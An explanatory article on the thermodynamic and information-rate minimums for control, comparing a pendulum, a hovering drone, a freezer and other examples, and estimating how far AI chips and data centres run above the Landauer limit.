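Suppose errors grow by a factor η at each time step and the controller receives R bits per step. With R bits, the controller can distinguish 2ᴿ regions, so each message can shrink its uncertainty by a factor of 2ᴿ. The error can shrink towards zero only if 2ᴿ is larger than η, or R > log₂ η. If errors double at each step, for example, the controller needs more than one bit per step. When errors grow in several independent directions, R must exceed the sum of the base-2 logarithms of their growth factors. The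 controller needs no information about directions in which errors shrink by themselves.

To control an error that grows as e^(λt) in continuous time, the controller must gain access to information about the state at a rate of at least λ nats per second, or λ/ln 2 bits per second. According to *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016), this minimum doesn't depend on communication delays or on whether the sensor transmits at regular times.

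The target's width does not appear in the formula because instability multiplies a small error by the same factor as a large one. Nair and colleagues construct a controller that shrinks the error exponentially towards zero at any rate above the threshold. If the controller receives R nats per second, an ideal scheme makes the error ten times smaller every 2.3/(R − λ) seconds. A narrower target takes longer to reach but does not require a higher rate to hold.

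*Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti, 2019) applied the theorem to a real pendulum, a plywood sheet 18 centimetres long with two small propellers to push it left or right. Its errors grow at a rate of 7.32 per second, doubling every 95 milliseconds, so the controller needs at least 10.56 bits per second.

When messages took at most 6 milliseconds to arrive, packets containing only 8.66 bits per second kept the pendulum upright. This is consistent with the theorem because the sensor transmitted only when the controller's estimate was wrong by a set amount, so a packet's arrival time also carried information. Longer delays made the timing less informative, and the packet size rose from 1 bit to 7 when delays could reach 15 milliseconds.

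For linear systems, similar methods apply to steering to a point and keeping the state within a region, and they give the same threshold. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that the two problems are fundamentally different for nonlinear systems. Nair and colleagues' threshold depends only on the dynamics close to the target, and their controller uses a higher rate for a limited time to bring the state there.

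Real systems also have noise, so the target's width matters again once it is small enough. Leighton and colleagues' general formula has separate terms for diffusion, drift and jumps. For one unstable variable with diffusion, it gives D/σ² + λ. The diffusion term dominates when σ is well below √(D/λ), and the instability term dominates when σ is well above it. If the bead in water were also unstable at the pendulum's rate of 7.32 per second, the two terms would be equal at a width of about 0.27 micrometres.

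With several variables, the data-rate theorem can be the stricter of the two limits. A frictionless pendulum's state (its angle and speed) has one direction in which errors grow and one in which they shrink at the same rate. These rates cancel in the drift term of Leighton and colleagues' formula, but under the data-rate theorem the controller still needs 7.32 nats per second.

### How the three compare

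| Disturbance | Minimum rate (nats per second) | Effect of a stricter target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random jumps with exit rate k | k ln(1/ε) | Making failures 10 times rarer adds 2.3k | Bit flipping once a second: 6.9 at 99.9%, 13.8 at 99.9999% |
| Diffusion with coefficient D | D/σ² | Making the target 10 times narrower multiplies the rate by 100 | 1-micrometre bead: about 5,000 at 10 nm, 500,000 at 1 nm |
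| Instability with growth rate λ and no noise | λ | Making the target 10 times narrower changes nothing | Pendulum: 7.3 at any width |

None of these formulas includes target narrowness in the strict sense, 1/f. Holding a bead to 10 nanometres takes the same power in a droplet as in a lake, even though the target is a far smaller share of the lake. The size of the lake affects only the one-time minimum for bringing the bead to the target from a random starting point. After that, only disturbances near the target matter, because the controller keeps the bead close to it.

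The disturbance entropy rate is therefore the better guide to the cost of holding a target, though a narrower target can raise that rate, as it does for diffusion. Heat leaks also add entropy, and for everyday objects they can add far more than any entry in the table.

### When the information rate is also a heat rate

The data-rate theorem and Leighton and colleagues' main result concern information, and neither directly sets a minimum energy. Leighton and colleagues also show that the controller must release at least kT of heat per nat of disturbance entropy. The bound assumes that the controller has its own state, is in contact with surroundings at temperature T, and never changes at exactly the same instant as the system. It also assumes that the controller's push depends only on its own state, not directly on the system's.

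A motor whose force depends on a number in the controller's memory meets the last condition, but a spring does not, because its pull depends directly on the position of the attached object. This dependence still counts as information under Leighton and colleagues' definition, but no memory has to record the position and later erase it, so the heat minimum does not apply.

Horowitz and colleagues derived the same minimum for jumps and diffusion without using information. Their result is a lower bound on entropy production, and for states of equal energy it gives the same formulas for the bit and the bead. Horowitz and England (2018), in *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution*, show that it also applies to a separate feedback device. They found an exception in chemical systems that exchange molecules with their surroundings,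 where holding the total number of molecules away from its usual value can in principle require no continuing power. Holding an unusual mixture at a given total still requires it.

In *Energetic cost of feedback control*, Ehrich, Still and Sivak (2022) calculated the work for a specific controller, a trap that follows a particle in a fluid. The trap moves quickly to the particle, then stays still while the particle wanders. Each move takes extra work of at least kT times the reduction in uncertainty about the trap's position relative to the particle. They also describe a procedure that reaches this minimum. A controller that predicts the particle's next position needs less work because less uncertainty is left to remove.

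Accurate control requires a higher information rate than the disturbance entropy rate. Dechant, Hüpfl and colleagues (2025), in *Precision and cost of feedback cooling*, studied lasers that cool a levitated particle by holding its velocity near zero. The inverse-square law also applies to the spread in velocity. Imperfect measurements make the controller's force differ from the ideal force. Reducing this difference requires a higher information rate, and eliminating it would require an infinite rate.

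In their worked example, cooling particles of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms from 300 kelvin to 1.5 millikelvin has an entropy cost of about 10⁻¹⁵ watts. The cooling force comes from light, which exerts very little force for its power, so producing that force takes at least 1.8 microwatts even under ideal conditions, more than 10⁸ times the entropy cost. Experiments typically use about 1 milliwatt.

### When holding is free

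A table can support a heavy bag indefinitely without using energy, but a person holding it gets tired. Pavlichin, Quek and Weissman (2019), in *Minimum Power to Maintain a Nonequilibrium Distribution of a Markov Chain*, take this comparison from the physicist Richard Feynman. The bag pulls against protein molecules that move randomly along the muscle fibres, and the person burns fuel to counteract the pull. If the arm were frozen solid, it could hold the bag without using energy.

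Horowitz and colleagues' minimum assumes that the controller can't change the energy of each state. A controller that can change these energies can make the target the system's natural equilibrium. Horowitz and England's rule for this is to set each state's energy to −kT ln p, where p is the desired probability of that state. Jumps into and out of the target then balance, and the system stays there with no further power. The minimum energy needed is the one-time change in free energy.

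For the bit, this means raising the fault state 6.9 kT above the correct one for 99.9 per cent reliability, or 13.8 kT for 99.9999 per cent. For the bead, it means attaching a spring with a stiffness of kT/σ². Holding the bead's spread to 1 nanometre requires a stiffness of 0.004 newtons per metre, less than that of many microscopic cantilevers. Slowly stiffening the spring to narrow the spread from 10 nanometres to 1 takes a one-time 2.3 kT of energy. A feedback controller without a spring uses that much every 5 microseconds to maintain the 1-nanometre spread.

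A high barrier also holds a target, by reducing the exit rate rather than changing the equilibrium. *Designing Memory Bits with Dissipation lower than the Landauer's Bound* (2018) describes this as how a memory bit keeps its value for a long time. Each kT added to the barrier's height cuts the exit rate by a factor of e. A particle with a billion chances per second to cross gets over a 40 kT barrier about once in seven years on average, and a 60 kT barrier less than once in three billion years. The minimum holding power falls in proportion to the exit rate, so it soon becomes negligible as the barrier rises. A sorted pack of cards stays sorted for a similar reason, because thermal motion almost never moves a card past its neighbours.

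If the barrier is too low for the storage time required, the memory needs refreshing. Chiuchiù, López-Suárez and colleagues (2017), in *Cost of remembering a bit of information*, studied a refresh that squeezes a spreading distribution back into the middle of its well. It does not correct a bit that has already crossed the barrier. They measured the work using a cantilever with a tiny magnet on its tip and an electromagnet that changed its effective stiffness. Slow refreshes took close to the minimum work of kT ln(σ₁/σ₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the distribution's widths before and after the refresh.

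They calculate that frequent, gentle refreshes can bring the total energy used as close to zero as desired for any given storage time and failure probability. In that limit the memory is always refreshing, which in effect permanently reshapes its well, and nobody can use it. A usable memory has to refresh in a limited time, and friction then raises the energy by orders of magnitude.

Pavlichin and colleagues consider controllers that can prevent exits as well as reverse them. They measure cost by how far the statistics of the controlled system's jumps depart from those of the uncontrolled system. For a bit that flips once a second, this measure is 0.94 nats per second at 99.9 per cent reliability and never exceeds 1, however high the reliability. The logarithm disappears because a controller that prevents flips does not have to find out when they happen. They interpret the measure as total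 energy use, but it is not a minimum on heat, because a barrier that prevented the flips would have a positive value even if it used no power.

A target can be held without using energy only when someone can build a suitable structure and the target stays the same. Horowitz and England note that setting every state's energy separately requires very fine control, which is often impractical. Cells can't change the energies of their proteins, so they burn fuel continuously to keep the proteins from clumping. A structure also has to withstand whatever disturbs it. A barrier of 60 kT (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) stops thermal noise, but a single photon of visible light has more energy than that.

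## When is the thermodynamic minimum for everyday steering large?

The thermodynamic minimum for a drone holding its position in wind is about 10⁻¹⁸ watts, which is negligible. For a household freezer, the minimum is several watts, a sizeable share of the electricity it uses. The freezer's minimum is much larger because the freezer has to control the thermal state of everything inside it, while the drone has to control only a few large-scale variables, such as height and tilt.

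### A drone in wind

*Embodied Intelligence for Sustainable Flight* (Elmkaiel, Schmitt and Muehlebach, 2025) describes a 340-gram flying robot that stayed within 6 centimetres of its target along each axis for most of a 30-second test. Locating the robot to about 4 millimetres within that 12-centimetre range requires distinguishing 32 positions, which takes 5 bits. If a controller needs the same relative precision for three coordinates and three angles, ten times a second, it receives 6 × 5 × 10 = 300 bits per second. Erasing bits at that rate at 300 kelvin takes at least 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts.

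The disturbance entropy rate suggests that 300 bits is more than a drone needs. Gusts change a drone's velocity, so the D/σ² formula for diffusion applies to the spread in velocity. If an uncontrolled drone's velocity would spread by 0.5 metres per second in the first second, and the controller keeps the spread to 0.1 metres per second, the minimum is 12.5 nats per second for each direction, or 54 bits per second for all three.

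Instability adds little to the minimum. In an early design of the robot, roll errors grew at a rate of 9.5 per second. By the data-rate theorem, controlling them required at least 14 bits of information per second. Elmkaiel and colleagues then lowered the robot's centre of mass and put a kink in its steering flaps. Roll errors now shrink by themselves, so the theorem requires no information about them.

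Real controllers handle more data than the minimum. The robot's controller works with 16 values, such as positions and speeds, 100 times a second. If it stores each as a 32-bit number and overwrites them all each time, it erases about 51,000 bits per second. Erasing them takes only 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts at the Landauer floor.

An ordinary 950-gram quadcopter, which the same team tested for comparison, used 145 watts per kilogram to hover in still air, or 138 watts in total. That is 1.6 × 10²⁰ times the minimum for 300 bits per second. Other drones are also far above the minimum. A 27-gram quadcopter needs about 8 watts, and *Modelling Power Consumptions for Multi-rotor UAVs* (2022) reports around 300 watts for a larger commercial model.

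Most of this power is actuation work. To stay up, a drone must give the air downward momentum at a rate equal to its own weight. For an ideal rotor, the power this takes is

P = (mg)^(3/2) / √(2ρA),

where mg is the drone's weight, ρ is the density of the air and A is the total area the rotors sweep. *C-ZUPT* (2025), a paper on drone navigation, models a 0.97-kilogram quadcopter with four rotors 25 centimetres across. The ideal formula gives 42 watts for it, and the paper's own model, which allows for losses in the rotors, gives 79. Doubling the weight multiplies the power by 2.8, and quadrupling the rotor area halves it. The accuracy of the hovering does not appear in the formula.

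The 42 watts applies only to a machine that stays up by pushing air down, so it isn't a thermodynamic minimum either. A tethered balloon or a drone that has landed on a shelf can stay at the same height without using any power.

Flight tests show the same dependence on weight and airflow. Tseng, Chau and colleagues (*Autonomous Recharging and Flight Mission Planning for Battery-operated Autonomous Drones*, 2017) hung different payloads from a two-kilogram drone and found that its hover power rose almost linearly with the load. This fits the formula, because the drone can carry only 500 grams and the curve is nearly straight over that small range. The drone also used less power flying into a headwind than with a tailwind, because air moving across the rotors gave it extra lift, which at its low speed outweighed the extra drag.

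*Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes a model that adds up the power a drone needs to overcome the drag from producing lift, the drag on its rotor blades and the drag on its frame. As airspeed increases, the total can fall at first and then rise at higher speeds. Wind can therefore make a drone harder to steer while reducing the power it uses.

Elmkaiel and colleagues' robot has no propellers. It hovers in a vertical wind tunnel by turning four flaps to catch more or less of the rising air. It uses only 3.4 watts, or 10 watts per kilogram, because the updraft carries its weight. That figure excludes the power for the tunnel's fans. In a similar updraft, the 950-gram quadcopter still needed 68 watts per kilogram.

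Better information can reduce actuation work. In *C-ZUPT*'s simulations, a drone used 79 watts on average when it received a position reading every second time step. With one reading every 200 steps, its errors grew between readings and the controller made larger corrections, which raised the average to 116 watts. The 37-watt difference is enough to erase 10²² bits per second at the Landauer limit, so the extra readings save far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for handling them.

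### A freezer in a warm room

Consider a freezer at 255 kelvin (−18 °C) in a room at 295 kelvin (22 °C), with 50 watts of heat leaking in. To keep its temperature steady, it must remove 50 joules every second. The second law sets the least power P that this takes:

1. Removing 50 watts of heat at 255 kelvin takes 50/255 = 0.196 joules per kelvin of entropy out of the freezer each second.
2. The room receives that heat plus the energy that drives the process, so its entropy rises by (50 + P)/295 each second.
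3. The room must gain at least as much entropy as the freezer loses, so (50 + P)/295 ≥ 50/255.

This gives P ≥ 50 × (295 − 255)/255 = 7.8 watts. Engineers call this bound the Carnot minimum, after Sadi Carnot, who found the corresponding limit for heat engines in 1824.

Counting bits gives the same figure. One bit of entropy is 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, so the freezer has to lose about 2.05 × 10²² bits per second. The 50 watts of heat carries 1.77 × 10²² of these into the room. Extra heat must carry the other 2.8 × 10²¹ bits per second. At 295 kelvin the Landauer floor is 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so this takes at least 7.8 watts.

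Both calculations apply the second law, so their agreement is not independent evidence for either figure. But it lets us compare the freezer with the drone in bits per second, and the freezer has to get rid of about 10¹⁹ times as many.

*Maxwell's Refrigerator* (Mandal, Quan and Jarzynski, 2013) describes a device that would cool by writing random bits to memory. It has two states and touches a cold body, a hot body and a moving tape of memory bits. Each time it changes a 0 on the tape to a 1, it absorbs a fixed amount of energy from the cold body and later releases it to the hot one. If the tape starts as all 0s, heat therefore flows from cold to hot without any work, and the tape ends up as a random mixture of 0s and 1s. To move 50 watts out of the freezer, the device would have to write at least 2.8 × 10²¹ bits of entropy per second. At that rate it would fill a one-terabyte drive in 3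 nanoseconds, and erasing the record at room temperature would take the same 7.8 watts.

A household fridge or freezer typically uses about 350 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 40 watts. For a freezer that heat leaks into at 50 watts, the thermodynamic minimum would be about a fifth of that average. Without a smaller leak, better compressors could therefore reduce its electricity use at most fivefold.

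In *Determining the heat flow through the cabinet walls of household refrigerating appliances*, Paul, Baumhögger and colleagues (2020) calculate the heat leak as k·A times the temperature difference, where k measures how easily heat passes through the walls and A is their area. A 50-watt leak across 40 kelvin means a k·A of 1.25 watts per kelvin. As the insulating foam aged in four refrigerators that Paul and colleagues monitored, k·A rose by between 3.6 and 11.5 per cent over 14 months. The same rise would raise the example freezer's floor to between 8.1 and 8.7 watts.

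With the leak written this way, the minimum power is k·A × (T_room − T_freezer)²/T_freezer. Setting the freezer 10 kelvin colder raises the minimum from 7.8 to 12.8 watts, because more heat leaks in and each joule takes more work to remove. Halving k·A halves the minimum. A freezer at 255 kelvin needs no power if the room is also at 255 kelvin. Horowitz and colleagues' minimum for random jumps likewise depends on how far the target is from equilibrium and how fast the system returns to equilibrium.

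Holding the temperature more precisely adds almost nothing to the thermodynamic minimum. A thermostat that distinguishes tenths of a degree instead of whole degrees needs 3.3 more bits per reading. At one reading per second, this adds about 10⁻²⁰ watts.

### Large-scale variables and bulk matter

The thermodynamic minimum for reaching a target depends on what has to change physically, and the number of variables in the target's description does not predict it. Moving the drone by a metre leaves the random motion of its atoms unchanged, even though its target has six coordinates. A freezer's target is a single temperature, but turning a kilogram of water at room temperature into ice at 255 kelvin removes energy and entropy from 3 × 10²⁵ molecules and takes at least 35 kilojoules of work.

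An experiment at LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory in the United States, illustrates the difference with a target that is very cold but takes very little energy to reach at the thermodynamic minimum. *Approaching the motional ground state of a 10-kg object* (2021) describes how feedback cooled the motion of a 10-kilogram oscillator from room temperature to 77 billionths of a kelvin. The "object" is the combined motion of four 40-kilogram mirrors, as the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics (2021) explains. The researchers measured the disturbances to each mirror and cancelled them with electromagnets, according to MIT News.

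This temperature describes one mode of the mirror's motion, whose entropy falls by the logarithm of the temperature ratio. The ratio is about 4 billion, so the entropy falls by 22 nats, which takes at least 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules to achieve once. Pushing on the whole mirror does not cool the atoms inside it. By contrast, cooling 10 kilograms of quartz close to absolute zero would take at least 0.9 megajoules, or 10²⁵ times as much, based on its tabulated entropy and heat content.

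Stacking a warehouse, like flying the drone, has a thermodynamic minimum far below the energy needed to move anything. There are about 2 to the power 118,000 ways to put 10,000 different boxes into 10,000 slots, so reaching one particular arrangement from a random start takes at least 118,000 kT ln 2, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Lifting a single 10-kilogram box by a metre takes 98 joules. Sliding it a metre across a floor takes perhaps 30 joules against friction, whether it has to stop within a centimetre of a mark or within a millimetre.

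Purifying a chemical, like cooling a freezer, has a large thermodynamic minimum, even if the chemical's temperature never changes. Separating a mole of an evenly mixed gas into its two components takes at least 1.7 kilojoules at 300 kelvin, the same minimum as for compressing it to half its volume, because every molecule has to end up in the correct half of the container. Seawater contains roughly 1,100 moles of dissolved ions per cubic metre. Extracting a cubic metre of fresh water from a large volume of seawater takes at least kT for each of those ions, about 2.7 megajoules in total.

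Extreme purity adds little to this minimum. Removing an impurity that makes up 1 per cent of a mole of liquid takes at least about 140 joules. If one part per million is left, the minimum for removing that too is only 0.04 joules more, because so few molecules remain. In practice, removing those last molecules may take far more energy than the minimum. A sealed bottle then keeps the chemical pure without using power.

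A quantum processor has targets of both kinds. Suppose it operates at 0.02 kelvin and its refrigerator has to remove 20 microwatts of heat at that temperature. Pumping this heat into a room at 300 kelvin takes at least 0.3 watts, since each joule removed requires 15,000 joules of work. The processor also has to reset its qubits, the quantum version of bits. Resetting 1,000 of them a million times a second takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹² watts. The minimum power for keeping the processor cold is therefore 10¹¹ times the minimum for resetting its qubits.

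### Is refrigeration a kind of steering?

One might object that the 7.8 watts is the power needed for refrigeration, not for steering. The thermostat only switches the compressor on and off, which requires no more than a few bits per second. Nothing in the freezer measures or records 2.8 × 10²¹ bits per second. The refrigerant absorbs heat from whatever touches its pipes.

A freezer fits Flint's definition of an optimizing system because its contents approach 255 kelvin from a wide range of starting temperatures, and return to it after someone leaves the door open for a minute. The thermodynamic minimum for steering is the same whether a memory records the entropy or a refrigerant carries it away.

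In some devices, refrigeration and feedback are the same process. *On-chip Maxwell's demon as an information-powered refrigerator* (2015) describes an electronic circuit in which one part, the demon, responds to the electrons in another part, the system. When the demon begins interacting with the system, the system stops generating heat and the demon starts generating it. Electrons cannot carry this heat across directly because they cannot pass between the two parts. The paper treats the demon's two states as a one-bit memory, and the demon's heat as the cost of erasing it.

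In Mandal and colleagues' model, blank bits can power cooling, but the device can also run in reverse. If the tape has only a slight excess of 0s and the temperature difference is large, heat flows from hot to cold and the device makes the tape more orderly. A temperature difference can therefore power the erasure of bits.

Someone could still use the word "steering" only for what a controller does with information. The minimum would then be negligible in all of these examples, but the freezer would use the same amount of electricity, because the 7.8 watts would count as refrigeration instead.

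What people can generalise about steering depends on which meaning they use. In the narrow sense, steering takes almost no energy, but achieving the goal may still take a lot. *Impact of ageing on the energy efficiency of refrigerating household appliances*, a summary from the International Institute of Refrigeration, reports that household fridges and freezers use almost 4 per cent of the world's electricity. Steering in the wide sense can have a large minimum energy, though this doesn't imply that more demanding goals generally need more energy. A freezer's minimum grows with the size of its walls and the temperature difference across them, and hardly at all with the precision of its thermostat.

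Cooling can also serve another goal, as in a data centre, where it removes heat that the chips produce. Its energy use then counts as part of the controller's computation, and is not evidence of how large the thermodynamic minimum is for the chips' task.

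## How far above the Landauer floor do AI chips and data centres run?

On NVIDIA's newest AI chips, a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about half a picojoule, or 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If each operation counts as erasing 16 bits, this energy is roughly ten million times the Landauer floor. Conventional chips may eventually become a few hundred times more efficient, which would still leave them tens of thousands of times above the floor. Chips that recycle their energy or compute with thermal noise could in principle get much closer, but the ones engineers have built so far save little energy or perform only small tasks.

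### Energy per operation

A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, mainly multiplies and adds numbers. Each number has a fixed length, often 16 bits, though newer systems also use 8 or 4. Chip makers publish how many operations a chip can perform per second, and dividing the chip's power by that rate gives the energy per operation.

NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022, is the usual baseline. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists its power as 700 watts and its peak rate as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

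1. Each operation takes 700 ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 0.71 picojoules.
2. Erasing 16 bits at 300 kelvin takes at least 16 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ = 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.
3. The H100 therefore uses about 15 million times the floor.

Later chips are somewhat more efficient. Meta's MTIA needed 0.48 picojoules per operation, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). NVIDIA says its latest chip, Rubin, performs 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. AgentWiki lists Rubin's maximum power as about 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the operating mode. These figures imply 0.45 to 0.58 picojoules per operation, or 10 to 13 million times the floor.

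Rubin's efficiency improves more at lower precision. It can perform 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in training, using 0.05 to 0.07 picojoules for each. If a 4-bit operation counts as four erasures, this energy is about 5 million times the Landauer floor.

### Why count 16 erasures?

Tkachenko counts 16 erasures per multiplication in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a convention, because Landauer's principle doesn't assign a fixed number of erasures to a multiplication. One way to justify it is to consider a circuit that multiplies two random 16-bit numbers, rounds the product to 16 bits and discards the inputs. The circuit starts with 32 random bits and ends with at most 16, so it loses at least 16.

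In practice the chip keeps many of its inputs, such as a neural network's weights (the numbers set during training), which stay in memory for the next calculation. On a reversible computer of the kind Bennett described, the number of erased bits would be zero.

*The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) shows how the count depends on the data. It considers a robot planning program that repeatedly overwrites one predicted state with the next. Each overwrite loses only the information about the old state, Z, that can't be recovered from the new one, Z′. This loss is the conditional entropy H(Z|Z′), which is zero when each new state determines the old one. The paper states the corresponding heat bound but doesn't calculate its value, which depends on the particular model.

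The gap can also be estimated by counting transistor switches. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, so Ho and colleagues calculate that it has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs in a cycle. Typically about 10 per cent of a chip's transistors switch in any cycle, which gives roughly 15,000 switches per operation. Each switch uses 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules if all the chip's power goes into switching. If each switch counts as one erasure, the H100 runs about 17,000 times above the floor, rather than 15 million times.

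Both figures describe the same chip. It switches about 900 transistors for each of the 16 bits in the first count, and each switch takes 17,000 times the energy of an ideal erasure. Multiplying 900 by 17,000 gives about 15 million. Simpler circuits could reduce the 900, and better transistors and wires could reduce the 17,000.

### Energy per token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Tkachenko estimates the energy per token for a network with 65 billion weights. The network performs two operations per weight for each token, or 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations. At 16 erasures per operation, the Landauer benchmark is 6 × 10⁻⁹ joules per token, which Tkachenko rounds to 10⁻⁸. Current hardware uses about 1 joule per token, or about 10⁸ times the benchmark. This ratio is ten times the ratio for a single operation.

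One joule for 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations is 7.7 picojoules per operation, compared with 0.71 for an H100 at its peak rate. The figures differ partly because a chip generating text has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token, which often leaves its arithmetic circuits idle. Tkachenko's figure for current hardware also draws on measurements from 2023, when chips were less efficient.

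The gap per token is smaller in training, because a chip can process many tokens together and use each weight many times after fetching it once. For a model with 671 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token, Tkachenko estimates 0.1 joules per token on current hardware against a benchmark of about 10⁻⁸ joules, a gap of 10⁷ that matches the one per operation. All of these are order-of-magnitude estimates.

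*Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports a far larger gap, a factor of 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰, from measurements of 0.4 to 7 joules per token. Dividing the energy per token by the gap gives a limit of a few times 10⁻²⁰ joules. That is about the floor for erasing 17 bits, enough to specify one token in a vocabulary of 100,000. A limit this low leaves out all the intermediate arithmetic, so the larger gap does not imply that the chips are less efficient.

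| What is counted | Actual energy (joules) | Erasures counted | Multiple of the Landauer floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transistor switch, H100 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 | 17,000 |
| One 16-bit operation, H100 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 16 | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| One 16-bit operation, Rubin | 4.5–5.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 16 | 1.0–1.3 × 10⁷ |
| One token written, 65 billion weights | about 1 | 2 × 10¹² | about 10⁸ |
| One token, counting only the output | 0.4–7 | about 17 | 10¹⁹–10²⁰ |

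The Landauer benchmark isn't a lower limit for every kind of machine. Tkachenko calculates that an ideal analogue network could process a token with about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or a few kT for each of about a million coordinates (the values of its artificial neurons). This network is the elastic structure, which has one stable state per input and so nothing to erase. The digital benchmark instead counts the 10¹¹ multiplications, which the structure performs by settling into shape.

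Slowly training an ideal analogue network with 671 billion weights would take kT per weight, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ joules in total. Tkachenko estimates that digital training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹² joules.

Tkachenko tested the theory by simulating a small network that reads handwritten digits. When the work fell below the thermal scale, the network's accuracy collapsed towards chance. The theory does not yet cover attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. It also leaves out the energy needed to hold the weights in place or move data in and out. The figure of 10⁻¹⁴ joules is therefore a theoretical target, and no one has a design for a language model that would reach it.

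### Switching, voltage and wires

A conventional chip represents a bit by the electric charge on a wire. Charging and then discharging the wire dissipates energy CV², where C is its capacitance and V is the supply voltage. From the H100's power, Ho and colleagues infer that each switching transistor charges about 240 nanometres of wire, assuming a supply of 1 volt. Charging that length of wire takes about 300 electrons, and each one loses about 39 kT of energy as it drops through 1 volt. The switch therefore dissipates about 12,000 kT, compared with the Landauer floor of 0.69 kT.

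Reliability accounts for only a small part of this energy. At 10 per cent activity, an H100 makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second. To keep thermal errors below one a year, the chance of an error per switch must be less than 2 × 10⁻²⁷, which requires an energy barrier of about 61 kT, some 90 times the Landauer floor. A device that raised and lowered the barrier slowly could recover most of that energy, but conventional circuits discharge abruptly and lose it as heat.

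The energy CV² depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering the supply from 0.7 volts, which is typical today, to 0.2 volts would reduce it twelvefold. But a transistor never switches off completely, and at room temperature a change of 60 millivolts alters its current by at most a factor of ten. At 36 millivolts, the lowest voltage at which a transistor can in theory still act as a switch, its on current is only about four times its off current. Ho and colleagues consider this voltage impractical for complex circuits and take 0.1 volts as an optimistic limit.

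Leakage through switched-off transistors was once a serious threat to efficiency. If every transistor in an H100 leaked 10 billionths of an ampere, as transistors in some older designs do, the chip would lose 520 watts even when idle. FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised channel, leak so little that the same calculation gives about 0.01 watts.

The circuit is also more complicated than the arithmetic requires. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, the chip has about ten times that many per operation. The extra transistors provide control, reliability and speed. Specialised chips can share control circuits among more multipliers, but they can do fewer kinds of work.

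### Memory and waiting

Fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than computing with it. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives 1.31 picojoules for a 32-bit operation on a chip made with 7-nanometre technology, and about 1,300 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from memory outside the chip. Most of the difference comes from charging the long wires that carry the signal.

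*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) considers a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each. The weights occupy 14 gigabytes, and fetching them all at 20 picojoules per bit takes 2.2 joules. The 14 billion operations for one token would take only 0.01 joules on an H100 at its peak rate. The paper treats the 2.2 joules as a lower bound on the energy per token, but that holds only if the model writes a single token at a time. A chip serving 100 users together can fetch each weight once and use it for 100 tokens, which cuts the memory energy to 0.02 joules per token. Some memory is also more efficient, and Ho and colleagues put a typical access at about 5 picojoules per bit.

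Reading a prompt and writing an answer also use memory differently, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt together but normally writes an answer one token at a time. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) therefore calculates the energy for each phase separately, as the sum of an arithmetic term and a memory term.

Moving the processor closer to the memory to save energy has given mixed results in tests. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* cites an independent evaluation in which a commercial chip of this type, made by UPMEM, used 11 to 20 per cent less energy for some database operations and 58 per cent more for others.

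A chip that is waiting for data still uses power. *Energy Calculus* (2026) divides a chip's power into a dynamic part, which depends on its activity, and a static part, which it draws whenever it is on. The static part includes leakage, refreshing the memory and distributing the clock signal that keeps the circuits in step. A chip at 10 per cent of its capacity therefore uses much more than 10 per cent of its peak power. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) describes a chip that made little progress 40 per cent of the time but drew static power throughout. Slow networks, disks or ordinary processors elsewhere in the system can cause the same waste.

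### Cooling and power delivery

The chips use less than half the electricity of an AI data centre at peak operation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's use of computing and power, estimates the rest in three steps:

1. The other parts of a server, such as ordinary processors and internal connections, multiply the power of the AI chips by 1.53.
2. Networking and other equipment outside the servers multiply it by a further 1.14.
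3. Cooling, lighting and losses in power delivery multiply it by 1.4.

Together these give a factor of 2.44, which makes the chips' share about 41 per cent. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives a higher share, 50 to 60 per cent, for cloud companies' large data centres. Either way, the overhead accounts for a factor of at most about 2.5 in a gap of ten million. Eliminating it would lower electricity bills but would hardly change the comparison with the Landauer floor.

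NVIDIA claims better figures for Rubin. It says a 100-megawatt facility can hold 40,000 of the chips, which together perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second. That is 0.63 picojoules per operation, counting all the facility's power. Each chip, with its server and cooling, would have only 2.5 kilowatts. If a chip draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, almost nothing remains for the server and cooling at full power, so the chips would probably have to run below their maximum most of the time. The 0.63 picojoules is therefore best read as a specification for ideal conditions.

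### Data centres worldwide

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of 55 gigawatts, and it includes email, video streaming, banking and everything else that runs on remote servers. Data centres that focus on AI used 155 terawatt-hours, an average of 18 gigawatts and about 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

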